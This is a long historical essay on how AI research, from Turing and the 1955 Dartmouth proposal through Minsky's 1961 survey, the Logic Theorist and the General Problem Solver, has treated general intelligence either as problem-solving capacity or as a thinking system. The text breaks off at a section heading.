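# Problem-Solving Capacity or Thinking System: How Artificial Intelligence Has Framed General Intelligence Since the 1955 Dartmouth Proposal

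## Two ways to study general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that works across many kinds of situation, including ones its makers did not prepare it for. Researchers have studied it in two ways. Those who use the problem-solving framing start with problems that require intelligence in people, then build a machine to solve them and count how many it solves. Those who use the thinking-system framing start with the machine itself and ask how its parts fit together, how it reaches an answer, how it changes with experience and how it interacts with its surroundings.

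A teacher faces the same choice. Exam marks are a quick way to judge pupils, and usually a fair one, because pupils who understand a subject tend to do well in it. But a pupil who has memorised last year's answers can earn the same mark as one who understands the material. To tell them apart, the teacher has to find out how each pupil arrived at the answers.

Some researchers believe that the field of artificial intelligence (AI) set out to study thinking systems and ended up studying problems. In *Mesarovician Abstract Learning Systems*, Tyler Cody (2021) wrote that AI began as the study of how to realise thinking in computers, and that its focus then "drifted away from thinking in general towards problem solving in particular". Cody wanted to return to the original concern and offered a mathematical theory of learning systems as a way to do it.

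Cody spends little of the paper on history. He supports the first half of the claim by citing the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, the usual starting point of the field, and the second half mainly with the vocabulary of machine learning. Pei Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated in February 2026), gives a similar history with dates. According to Wang, AI began with the "thinking machine" as its ultimate goal, and the mainstream turned to special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so difficult. Both have reason to favor this version of events, since Wang builds general-purpose systems and Cody was arguing for a new theory.

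### Some definitions

Definitions of AGI differ mainly over what "general" has to cover, and Wang lists several readings. Some people want a machine that can solve every problem people can solve. Others want one that can solve every problem a computer could solve in principle. That requirement is exact, but no buildable machine meets it. In 2007, Wang and Ben Goertzel asked for the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". All of them want something like a new employee at a small hotel who takes bookings on Monday and copes with a burst pipe on Tuesday without having been told to expect one.

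Narrow AI is built for one kind of work. A spam filter may sort email faster and more accurately than any person, but it can't help with a plumbing problem.

A problem is well defined if a proposed answer can be checked mechanically. A sudoku is well defined because anyone can check the rows, columns and boxes to see whether the grid is right. Writing a good letter of condolence is not well defined, because there is no mechanical way to check whether the letter is good.

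In machine learning, where programs improve by adjusting themselves to data, a task consists of the outputs to be predicted and their relation to the inputs. The spam filter's outputs are "spam" and "not spam", and the relation is the probability of each, given a message's contents. The domain consists of the inputs and how often each kind occurs. Cody writes the domain as {X, P(X)} and the task as {Y, P(Y|X)}, where X is the inputs, Y is the outputs, and P is probability. If a bank gives its spam filter to a school, the domain changes even if the task does not, because the school receives a different mix of mail.

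A benchmark is a fixed task with shared data and a score that people use to rank systems. For example, ten thousand emails that people have sorted by hand into spam and not spam would be a benchmark if every company selling a spam filter reported the percentage its product got right.

A system is a set of parts together with the relations among them. In central heating, for example, the thermostat responds to the temperature of the room, the boiler responds to the thermostat, and the room warms up, which changes what the thermostat does next. Nobody could predict the temperature from the boiler alone. Cody uses a minimal mathematical version of this idea, in which a system is a relation on sets, in effect a record of which states of the parts can occur together.

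The two framings resemble a division that many AI students learn from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises how Russell and Norvig sort the field's goals by whether researchers want systems that think or systems that act, and by whether the standard is human performance or ideal rationality. The match is loose because an engineer who cares only about how a machine acts may still have to study its internal workings to make it act well.

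### Turing's substitution

The idea of judging a machine by its performance is older than the name "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that answering it from the ordinary use of the words "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a question based on a game.

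In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he has a man play the woman's part, which brings the game close to what people now call the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

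Typing keeps looks and voices out of the game, and the questions can be about almost anything. Turing's samples include a request for a sonnet, a chess position, and an addition that the witness gets wrong by 100 after a pause of half a minute. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning. He thought the original question, "Can machines think?", was "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

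Turing did not claim that the two questions were the same. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does. Such a machine could lose the game, so losing would be weak evidence that a machine cannot think. In a radio discussion with three other scholars, which the BBC broadcast on 14 and 23 January 1952 (Turing Digital Archive, *AMT/B/6*), he said only that the new question seemed "near enough for our present purposes".

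He also expected the test to reveal something about how a machine came by its answers. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied with the example of a viva voce, an oral examination that finds out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks the poet why "a summer's day" could not be a spring day, or a winter's day, and continues with further questions, which a recording of a sonnet could not answer. Turing also suggested building a "child machine" and educating it, which is a proposal about how a machine should develop, so his 1950 paper already contains both framings.

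Turing published the imitation game five years before the founders of AI wrote their proposal, so an interest in performance cannot by itself show that the field later drifted. The game is also not a well-defined problem, since a person has to judge the answers. Turing shifted the focus from thinking to performance, but he did not take the separate step of limiting performance to problems with checkable answers.

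### A machine that looks up every answer

The two framings differ over how to judge a machine that answers every question well because someone has stored every answer in it beforehand. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal with two others, raised this possibility in 1956 in the preface to *Automata Studies*, a collection of papers they edited. They observed that a machine with a large enough dictionary of responses would meet Turing's criterion without matching our ordinary idea of thinking. They suggested that a better definition would have to consider how a machine arrives at its answers, much as we distinguish a person who thinks a problem through from one who has memorised the solution.

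In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a detailed thought experiment to challenge the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Because there are only so many words, the number of conversations two people could type in an hour is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a team of programmers going through them all and keeping those in which the second speaker's remarks are sensible. To make the result convincing, the programmers might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

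The machine needs only to search this list. When the interrogator types a sentence A, it finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types out the next sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types out the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue like this for an hour, whatever the questions are. Yet Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any good pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of and put in the list.

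Block's argument excludes only one way of producing answers. He held that a computer could still be intelligent even though people made it. If programmers gave a machine general methods of learning and problem solving, they would not have written its replies, and the intelligence in them would be the machine's own. He also did not require a thinking machine to work as people do. He imagined Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films but whose psychology turns out to be quite different from ours, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

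Another objection is that Block had simply changed the meaning of "intelligent", a word we normally apply based on what people say and do. Block answered with an example in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so they are really playing each other. Anyone who learns of the trick stops admiring Jones's chess without redefining any word, because we already accept that performance can mislead.

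If the machine is conceivable, performance does not define thinking, because something could perform just as a thinker does without thinking. Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects this argument in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agreeing that the machine lacks intelligence but holding that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner processes. Anyone defending that reply has to identify a difference in behaviour that shows the lack of intelligence, and Block designed the machine so that an hour of questions would not reveal one.

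### The size of the table

A simpler machine gives an idea of the storage involved. It receives 100 yes-or-no inputs in a row and then reports whether the number of yeses was even or odd. An engineer could build it with a single switch that flips at every yes, or with a table that lists every possible sequence of inputs and the right answer for each. Both designs give exactly the same answers, but each extra input doubles the table, while the first design still needs only one switch. For 100 inputs, the table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that wrote a billion rows a second would take some 40 trillion years to finish it, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

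Conversation would require far more storage. Block used the psychologist George Miller's estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour-long test. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer in Turing's prediction, with 10⁹ binary digits of storage, could hold a one-digit answer for every history of up to 28 yes-or-no inputs, but not 29.

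Block did not think the numbers weakened his argument, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a logically possible machine is enough for that. If his opponents add a condition, and say that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, they are placing a requirement on what happens inside the machine, which is what he wanted them to admit.

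The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, granted that Block was right in principle and asked what we can conclude when an actual machine passes. He borrowed the idea of an interactive proof from theoretical computer science. A questioner who keeps asking unpredictable questions can become as confident as they like that the other party has some ability, but can never strictly prove it. Random typing, for instance, might produce a sensible conversation by luck, but each further question makes that less likely. Shieber argued that, on very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, a pass would also rule out the stored table.

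Shieber later put figures on this in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). He assumed a conversation of 200 words a minute, with five characters to a word and one bit of information per character. That is about 17 bits a second, so each additional second multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 100,000. A store the size of the universe could then hold every possible conversation only up to a length of about 37 seconds, and making it ten times as wide would add little more than half a second. Signals also take time to cross so large a store. When Shieber allowed for this, the limit fell to "no more than a few seconds", as he wrote in the blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

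So a machine that could withstand an hour of open questioning would have to work out its answers by some means much more compact than a lookup table. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson reports that several writers argue from this that we could explain such a small program's success only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this argument very interesting but declines to say whether a program's size could determine whether it has a mind. Still, the lookup table gives no reason to think that wide performance is poor evidence of thinking, because it is the only machine in the argument that performs without thinking, and nobody could build it.

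Shieber claimed only to have defeated Block's argument, and left open whether another argument against the test might succeed. The evidence has limits, because a compact program might still rely on a collection of tricks. Block suggested a hybrid that combined a modest number of stored conversations with some of the techniques of Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. That program, about two hundred lines long, picked out words like "father" and replied with a stock question. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block noted that the hybrid would not have to be perfect, since people also get bored and ramble in long conversations.

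How much we can learn from a good performance therefore depends on how many different questions the machine might have faced, compared with how many answers it could have stored. In an hour of free conversation, it might face vastly more questions than it could store answers to. But a benchmark of ten thousand emails requires only a table with ten thousand rows, which fits on any phone. If the maker of a spam filter has seen the emails and their labels, that table will get a perfect score.

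## The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 and the summer of 1956

In August 1955, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a study of "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire. They proposed that ten people work on it for two months the following summer. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth. Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in networks of nerve cells. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM and had helped to design its 701 computer. Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had founded information theory, the study of how to measure information and send it reliably.

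*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine can simulate it. This fits Cody's account of how AI began, because the conjecture is about intelligence and its parts rather than any particular problem. A machine that learned to tie shoelaces the way a child does would support the conjecture, even if it never learned anything else. McCarthy and colleagues did not say whether a simulation has to copy the way a person does something or only the result.

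### Four aims and seven topics

The Dartmouth proposal aimed to make machines that could use language, form their own concepts and abstractions, improve themselves, and "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Only the last aim clearly belongs to the problem-solving framing. Concept formation and self-improvement concern what goes on inside a machine and how it changes. Language use could fit either framing, since a researcher can grade a program's translations or study how it handles meaning.

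They then listed seven topics, which sort roughly as follows.

| Topic | What the authors wanted to study | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic computers | How to write programs that make full use of existing computers | Neither |
| Language | Whether much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules | Thinking system |
| Neuron nets | How to arrange model nerve cells so that they form concepts | Thinking system |
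| Size of a calculation | How to measure the efficiency of a way of solving a problem | Problem solving |
| Self-improvement | How a machine might improve itself | Thinking system |
| Abstractions | How a machine might form abstractions from sensory and other data | Thinking system |
| Randomness and creativity | Whether guided randomness separates creative thinking from merely competent thinking | Thinking system |

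Five of the seven topics concern a thinking system, but the proposal is less one-sided than that count suggests, because it says much more about how to study some topics than others. It has only three sentences on self-improvement. It admits that nobody had stated its idea about language precisely or worked out an example, and it calls its conjecture about creativity "clearly incomplete". In contrast, it defines the size of a calculation exactly and lists what a researcher would need next.

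The definition is of a well-defined problem. One way to solve such a problem is to try every possible answer in order. Someone who has forgotten the code of a three-digit padlock can do this in about 17 minutes, at one code a second. With ten digits, it could take 317 years. According to the proposal, ruling this method out requires a measure of how efficient a calculation is. That requires a way to measure the complexity of calculating devices, which in turn requires a theory of the complexity of functions.

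Even on this topic, the Dartmouth proposal was concerned with how a machine reaches its answers. A patient person and a clever one can both open a combination padlock, and they differ only in how many codes they try.

### What each author planned to do

Each author also wrote his own plan. *AI Magazine* omitted these plans when it reprinted the proposal in 2006, but they take up much of the 17-page typescript and are the best evidence of what the four men meant to work on.

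Shannon proposed two topics. The first was to apply information theory to computers and brain models, for example by asking how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. The second was to study a brain model together with its environment. Shannon wrote that a machine or animal can cope with only a limited range of environments, and that even the human brain adapts to the simpler features of its surroundings before the complex ones. He planned to describe a series of environments mathematically and develop a brain model that could adapt to each, starting with environments that were simple and indifferent to the machine.

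Shannon contrasted this with the usual talk of machines that prove theorems, write music or play chess. He hoped to work up to those activities in easy stages. This part of the proposal fits the thinking-system framing best, because Shannon treated the brain model and its surroundings as a single object of study and left the advanced activities until last.

Minsky started from a machine that learns by trial and error, which he thought was not difficult to design. In a complicated environment, it would learn very slowly unless it could form abstractions of both what it sensed and what its own actions did. Minsky wanted to pair the two so that the machine could predict what it would sense after a given action. It would then build an abstract model of its environment and try out solutions in the model before trying them in the world. He hoped to have a design almost ready for programming by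 the summer of 1956.

Rochester asked how a machine could show originality. He borrowed an idea from Kenneth Craik, who had suggested that the brain builds little engines to simulate the world and predict what will happen. If no one has been able to solve a problem, the engine must be wrong somewhere, and Rochester thought that people find the fault by trying partly random changes. Pure chance would not be enough, because a computer that executed a random instruction once every 10,000 steps would probably produce chaos and then stop.

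Rochester thought a researcher could reasonably either find out how the brain manages to be original and copy it, or choose a class of real problems that require originality and try to write a program that solves them. This is close to the choice between framing intelligence as a thinking system and framing it as problem-solving capacity. He thought either approach would probably succeed eventually, though he could not say how many years or generations it would take. So far he had worked mostly on the brain, with simulations of networks of nerve cells run on IBM's computers. The simulations taught him something about nerve cells but gave him no way to solve problems that require originality, because too many of the links between nerve cells and originality were unknown. Almost a year before the meeting, he was therefore already planning to write a program for "some limited class of problems"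 instead.

McCarthy planned to study how language is related to intelligence. He thought that people handle complicated matters by forming conjectures and testing them, and that the logical languages of the day were poorly suited to this. In English, people can argue briefly, make guesses, and comment on their own progress with a problem. McCarthy hoped to design an artificial language with the same advantages. His goal was to use it to program a machine to "learn to play games well and do other tasks".

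McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon may have had a financial reason to stress brains and thought. Grace Solomonoff writes in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* that McCarthy and Shannon had met Robert Morison, the Rockefeller Foundation's director of biological and medical research, to discuss what kind of proposal might get funded. But Minsky had already written a doctoral thesis on nerve nets, and Rochester had worked on originality for about five years, so they were not simply telling Morison what he wanted to hear.

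### A definition by behaviour

McCarthy defined the AI problem by behaviour in a later document, a mailing list he drew up after the meeting. In *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence Problem*, McCarthy (1956) took the problem to be building a machine whose behaviour people would call intelligent "if a human were so behaving". Some copies of the proposal include this list at the end, so the definition is easy to misdate. Grace Solomonoff quotes it together with the proposal, but adds in a footnote that it is missing from the copy belonging to Ray Solomonoff, a participant who later developed a mathematical theory of prediction.

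The definition is close to Turing's and would count Block's machine, with its stored conversations, as intelligent. Yet in the same year, McCarthy and Shannon objected to Turing's criterion because a lookup table could meet it. McCarthy may not have intended the sentence as a considered definition, since he offered it only "for the present purpose" of explaining a list of people who might want to receive documents. Defining intelligence by behaviour also does not limit it to well-defined problems. A machine that knew how to comfort a grieving friend would satisfy McCarthy's definition, although nobody could check its answers mechanically.

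### The summer of 1956

Accounts differ on how much money the organisers requested. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, remembered asking for $15,000 and receiving $7,500, but he warned that he was relying on memory and had not looked at any documents. The proposal gives a total of $13,500, although its listed items add up to only $13,000. The written total is better evidence than a recollection 32 years later, so the Foundation's grant, which Morison called "a modest gamble", was probably a little more than half of the request.

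According to Grace Solomonoff, McCarthy wrote to Morison in May 1956 that the group would concentrate on programming a computer to form concepts and generalisations, though this might change once people met. The plan was still to study a thinking system. The meeting ran from about 18 June to 17 August. Ray Solomonoff listed twenty attendees, but only he, Minsky and McCarthy stayed throughout, and a typical session had three to eight people.

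On 7 August, with ten days left, McCarthy asked the others whether they wanted to work on chess. Ray Solomonoff noted that Minsky was "very much against chess", Shannon was not very enthusiastic about its relevance to AI, and Rochester would go along with it if nobody had a better idea. The group never took up a joint project.

In his 1987 recollection, McCarthy wrote that most people came for short periods that did not all overlap, and that "there was no real joint work". Those already working on AI mainly continued as before, and those who mainly worked on other things did not switch to it. Nobody wrote a report on the summer. In *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), McCarthy blamed the lack of collaboration partly on the small grant but mainly on the participants, who all had their own research agendas.

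Only two groups had results from working programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers. "Minsky and I had theories," McCarthy wrote. Because logic and checkers have exact rules, a programmer can tell at once whether a proof is valid or who has won a game. Nobody could tell as quickly whether work on Shannon's brain models or Minsky's inner model of the world was making progress.

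Some of the people with working programs were interested in more than the problems those programs solved. Ray Solomonoff noted that Samuel was "entirely interested in the learning problem, not so much in checkers". Samuel used checkers as a convenient way to study learning, much as geneticists use fruit flies to study heredity.

Ray Solomonoff nevertheless worried about working this way. He wanted to look briefly at many problems that people can solve and find out what they have in common. He thought intense work on a single problem would mostly teach researchers about the difficulties peculiar to it. In his summing-up of the summer, he wrote that the others might eventually invent a thinking machine "simply by working more and more interesting special problems". Grace Solomonoff names seven participants, including Minsky and McCarthy, who preferred narrower and better-defined problems. In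 notes from 2005, Ray Solomonoff attributed this preference to what he called the "demo to sponsor" problem, in which people chose hard problems to show that their techniques were useful. He had taken part in the argument, and her history relies mainly on his notes, but his explanation is plausible for a project whose funder had just expressed doubts.

Minsky and Rochester both arrived with an interest in modelling brains, but Minsky's plans changed during the summer. He later said that Ray Solomonoff's scheme for making predictions with symbols had "completely replaced" his earlier ideas about neural networks. He also proposed a program for plane geometry that would draw a diagram and save much pointless work by trying to prove only statements that were true in it. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working theorem prover by 1959. It was the main program to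 come out of Minsky and Rochester's conversations.

### The name and the break with cybernetics

Several fields already dealt with thinking machines in the early 1950s. Norbert Wiener had defined cybernetics as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback, in which the effects of a system's actions change what it does next, as in a thermostat. Automata studies was the mathematical study of abstract machines that move from one state to another according to fixed rules.

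McCarthy wanted to separate the summer project from both. He and Shannon had been editing *Automata Studies*, and Shannon had insisted on a modest title that didn't suggest machine intelligence. McCarthy was disappointed by how few of the papers they received dealt with making machines behave intelligently. So when he named the summer project, he wrote in 1987, he "wanted to nail the flag to the mast". He vaguely remembered coming across the term "artificial intelligence" before, but nobody has found an earlier use.

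McCarthy also had reasons to avoid the word "cybernetics". Grace Solomonoff, citing a history by Nils Nilsson, writes that McCarthy thought cybernetics focused too much on analog feedback, which works with continuously varying quantities such as voltages rather than with symbols. He also did not want to accept the assertive Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

*Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, by the historian Ronald Kline (2011), uses unpublished archives to study the origins of the meeting and the relationships among cybernetics, automata studies and artificial intelligence. Grace Solomonoff, drawing on Kline's work, writes that many researchers regard the shift from the brain models of cybernetics and neural nets to programs that manipulate symbols as the main result of the summer. Melanie Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*,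 also thinks that the meeting separated the new field from several related ones, though it achieved no dramatic advances.

People from the older fields also attended, including the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. On 23 July he gave a talk about his homeostat, an electromechanical device with four connected units, each with a magnetic needle. The needles stayed near the centre while the system was stable. If a disturbance made a needle swing far enough to hit a stop, the machine changed some of its own connections, and it repeated this until the needles settled. Ashby called this ability to find a new stable arrangement ultrastability. It is a property of a machine and its surroundings together, since a change in the surroundings can make a stable arrangement unstable.

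Ashby's audience noticed two weaknesses. The homeostat had no memory of earlier solutions, so if it learned to handle situation A and then situation B, going back to A took as long as the first time. The time it needed also grew exponentially with the number of units. McCarthy thought the only real problem was how to speed up the search. Minsky later wrote that ultrastability seemed to be little more than a machine's tendency "to search until something stops it". This describes the homeostat's behavior fairly and identifies a serious weakness, but it leaves out the surroundings, which made the machine change its connections.

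This was the main thing that AI lost when it broke with cybernetics. Shannon's plan to develop brain models and environments side by side was close to Ashby's way of thinking, and it went no further at Dartmouth. There was a good reason for the break, since nobody at the meeting had shown how to get from a box that steadies four needles to anything like reasoning or language. The break was also gradual. McCarthy put Ashby on his mailing list, along with Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of neural nets. In 2006, McCarthy wrote that the split between imitating the nervous system and studying the problems the world presents had opened "perhaps even before 1956".

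### Minsky's survey of 1961

Four years after the meeting, Minsky wrote a survey of the new field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961), which divided it into five areas: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. In his summary, Minsky introduced these as the problems of "making computers solve really difficult problems", and he explained most of them by how they help with that, although the same list could almost be the chapters of a textbook on the mind.

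Minsky usually assumed that the problems were well defined, in much the same sense as in the proposal. A machine can in principle solve any such problem that has a solution by searching through all the possibilities, but a complete search of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, and one of chess about 10¹²⁰. Most of his other areas are ways to reduce the search. Pattern recognition helps a machine identify the kind of problem it faces, so that it uses only methods likely to work on it. Learning directs the search according to what has worked before.

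Planning breaks one large search into several small ones. Suppose a machine has to find a path of 20 steps and has ten choices at each step, which makes 10²⁰ possible paths. If it can first identify four evenly spaced points that the path must pass through, it needs only five searches of four steps each. Each search has 10,000 possible paths, so the total falls to 50,000.

Several topics from the 1955 proposal reappear in Minsky's 1961 survey, but with a different purpose. The proposal set out to classify the kinds of abstraction and find out how machines could form them. In the survey, Minsky wanted a machine to put situations into categories to help it choose a method, and he wrote that "distinctions which cannot be exploited are not worth recognizing". He also kept his idea of a machine that predicts the results of its actions, now partly as a way to reduce search. He suggested, though,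 rewarding such a machine for predictions that were both accurate and novel, which might give it a sort of curiosity. Creativity, which had its own heading in the proposal, has none in the survey.

Minsky also explained why he had little faith in machines that learn everything from reward. If a machine makes a million decisions during a chess game and then wins, it has to work out which of them deserve the credit. Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem and thought that many people working on random neural nets did not see how urgent it was. His example was a program by R. M. Friedberg designed to learn to write very simple computer programs. Whenever an attempt succeeded, the program became more likely to use the same individual instructions again. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. Friedberg's project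 had more success when it broke a problem into parts and solved them one at a time, without any rewards.

By 1961, the field was already organised around problem solving, at least as Minsky, one of its founders, described it. This was a decade or more before the turn to special-purpose solutions that Pei Wang places in the 1970s and 1980s. The two changes differ because Minsky was still looking for methods that would work on many kinds of problem. A heuristic is a method or trick that makes problem solving more efficient, and Minsky thought a heuristic program had to "work well on a variety of problems" to count as a success.

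Minsky defended this standard when the logician Hao Wang criticised the Logic Theorist. Wang had shown that other methods could prove the same theorems with far less computing. Minsky admired those methods and expected people to use them wherever they were available, but he replied that Newell, Shaw and Simon were less interested in proving these particular theorems than in "the general problem of solving difficult problems".

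## The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon studied problem solving because they wanted to explain how people think. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) reports that one of Simon's students remembered him telling his class in January 1956 that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. The machine was the Logic Theorist. Its makers proposed it as a model of human problem solving, so they cared how it found a proof as well as whether it did. Cody's contrast between "thinking in general" and "problem solving in particular" doesn't fit them, because they expected to explain thinking by studying problem solving.

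### How the Logic Theorist looked for proofs

The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The theorems in its second chapter follow from five axioms, statements they accepted without proof.

One of these theorems is "if p implies not-p, then not-p", where p stands for any statement. The Logic Theorist could prove it by substitution, which means replacing the letters in a statement it already had, such as the axiom "if p or p, then p". Replacing p with not-p gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". Whitehead and Russell defined "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be written as "p implies not-p", which gives the theorem.

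When no substitution worked, the program replaced the theorem with a different problem. In detachment, it looked for a known statement of the form "A implies the theorem" and tried to prove A. In chaining, which it used for theorems of the form "A implies C", it could look for a known statement "A implies B" and try to prove "B implies C". Several candidates for A or B might exist, and each could lead to further problems, so the search could grow quickly. The 1956 version stopped taking up new problems after more than 50 substitution attempts.

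These methods were heuristics and could miss a proof. The Logic Theorist could not prove "p or not-not-not-p", although anyone can confirm it by checking the case where p is true and the case where p is false. Some failures of this kind were acceptable in a model of human thinking, since people also miss proofs that a mechanical check would find.

Before the program ran on a computer, Simon's wife and children and some graduate students carried out its instructions by hand, each playing the part of a component. When Newell and Simon went to Dartmouth in the summer of 1956, the program was not yet fully running on a machine. It produced its first machine proof that August, on the JOHNNIAC computer at the RAND Corporation. The JOHNNIAC version went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two. For each theorem, it could use all the earlier ones in the book, including those it had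 failed to prove. Around this time the program found a shorter proof of theorem 2.85 than the one in the book. Simon showed it to Russell, who "responded with delight".

Moews later ran the hand-simulated program of 1956 on a computer, probably for the first time, after fixing several faults, one of which made it loop forever. It proved 40 of the 52 theorems. This doesn't mean that it was better than the JOHNNIAC version, because Newell, Shaw and Simon do not seem to have published the limits they set on time and memory. The result shows that the published method works roughly as they described, but that they were somewhat optimistic in May 1956, when their hand simulations suggested that it would prove the chapter's theorems.

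The repair also showed that the 1956 program could report that it had found a proof but could not print it. A mathematician who wanted proofs would have had little use for it. Moews and Shrager point out that this gap is a clue to what Newell and Simon thought was important enough to formalise, which was the search.

### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon next studied how people prove theorems. They found that people compared what they had with what they wanted, then looked for something that would reduce the difference. The researchers called this means-ends analysis, added it to the Logic Theorist, and eventually built a new program around it. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958), dated 30 December, gave an early account of this program, the General Problem Solver (GPS).

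GPS works with states, operators and differences. A state describes how things stand, such as the positions of the pieces in a puzzle. An operator is an action that changes one state into another, usually only under certain conditions. A difference is a way in which the current state falls short of the goal. States and operators together define what Anderson (1993) and other psychologists call a problem space, which contains every possible state and every move between states.

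The program has three types of goal, which Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, set out in a flow chart:

- Transform object a into object b. GPS compares the two. If they match, it has finished. If they differ, it sets itself the goal of reducing the difference, and then tries again to transform the result into b.
- Reduce the difference d between a and b. GPS consults a table that lists which operators are relevant to which differences, and sets itself the goal of applying one of them.
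- Apply operator q to object a. GPS checks whether a meets the conditions for q. If it does, GPS applies the operator. If it doesn't, GPS sets itself the goal of reducing the difference between a and those conditions.

Suppose Maria is at home and wants to be at the airport. The difference is distance, which a taxi can reduce. But the taxi has to be at her door first, and she can reduce this smaller difference with a phone call. If her phone is dead, she has to charge it before she can call. Each obstacle becomes a new goal of one of the same three types, so GPS can use the same short procedure at every level.

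GPS also needs a way to avoid pointless goals. In a logic example from the web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, the program drops one goal because it is no easier than a goal it already has. It then tries a different operator and reaches the answer at its sixteenth goal.

### Three disks and seven moves

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. In the three-disk version, disk 1 is the smallest and disk 3 the largest. The disks start on the left peg, and the player has to move them all to the right peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Researchers have since given the puzzle to language models.

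Each disk can be on any of three pegs, and the size rule fixes the order of disks that share a peg, so the puzzle has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states. The shortest solution takes seven moves.

A blind search uses no information about which moves bring the goal closer. It can, for example, examine every state one move from the start, then every state two moves away, and so on. The goal is seven moves away, and no state is further. The search must examine the 19 closer states, including the start, before the eight that are seven moves away. It therefore finds the goal between the 20th and 27th states it examines. A player making random legal moves would need about 142 moves on average.

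Difference reduction starts with the most important difference, which in this puzzle is the position of the largest disk, disk 3. It is on the left peg and should be on the right. GPS cannot move it yet because disks 1 and 2 are on top of it, so they have to go to the middle peg. Disk 2 cannot go there until disk 1 is off both the left and middle pegs, so the first move is to put disk 1 on the right peg.

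| Move | Purpose | Action | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1, 2, 3 | empty | empty |
| 1 | Free disk 2 | Disk 1 to right | 2, 3 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | Free disk 3 | Disk 2 to middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Clear the right peg for disk 3 | Disk 1 to middle | 3 | 1, 2 | empty |
| 4 | Put disk 3 in its final place | Disk 3 to right | empty | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 5 | Free disk 2 | Disk 1 to left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
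| 6 | Put disk 2 in its final place | Disk 2 to right | 1 | empty | 2, 3 |
| 7 | Put disk 1 in its final place | Disk 1 to right | empty | empty | 1, 2, 3 |

None of the seven moves is wasted, because a disk that is in the way must be kept off two of the three pegs, which leaves only one place to put it. The advantage of difference reduction over the blind search grows with the number of disks. With ten disks there are 59,049 states, and the blind search would have to examine 58,025 of them before reaching the goal. Difference reduction would solve the puzzle in 1,023 moves, the fewest possible.

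### Comparing the program with people

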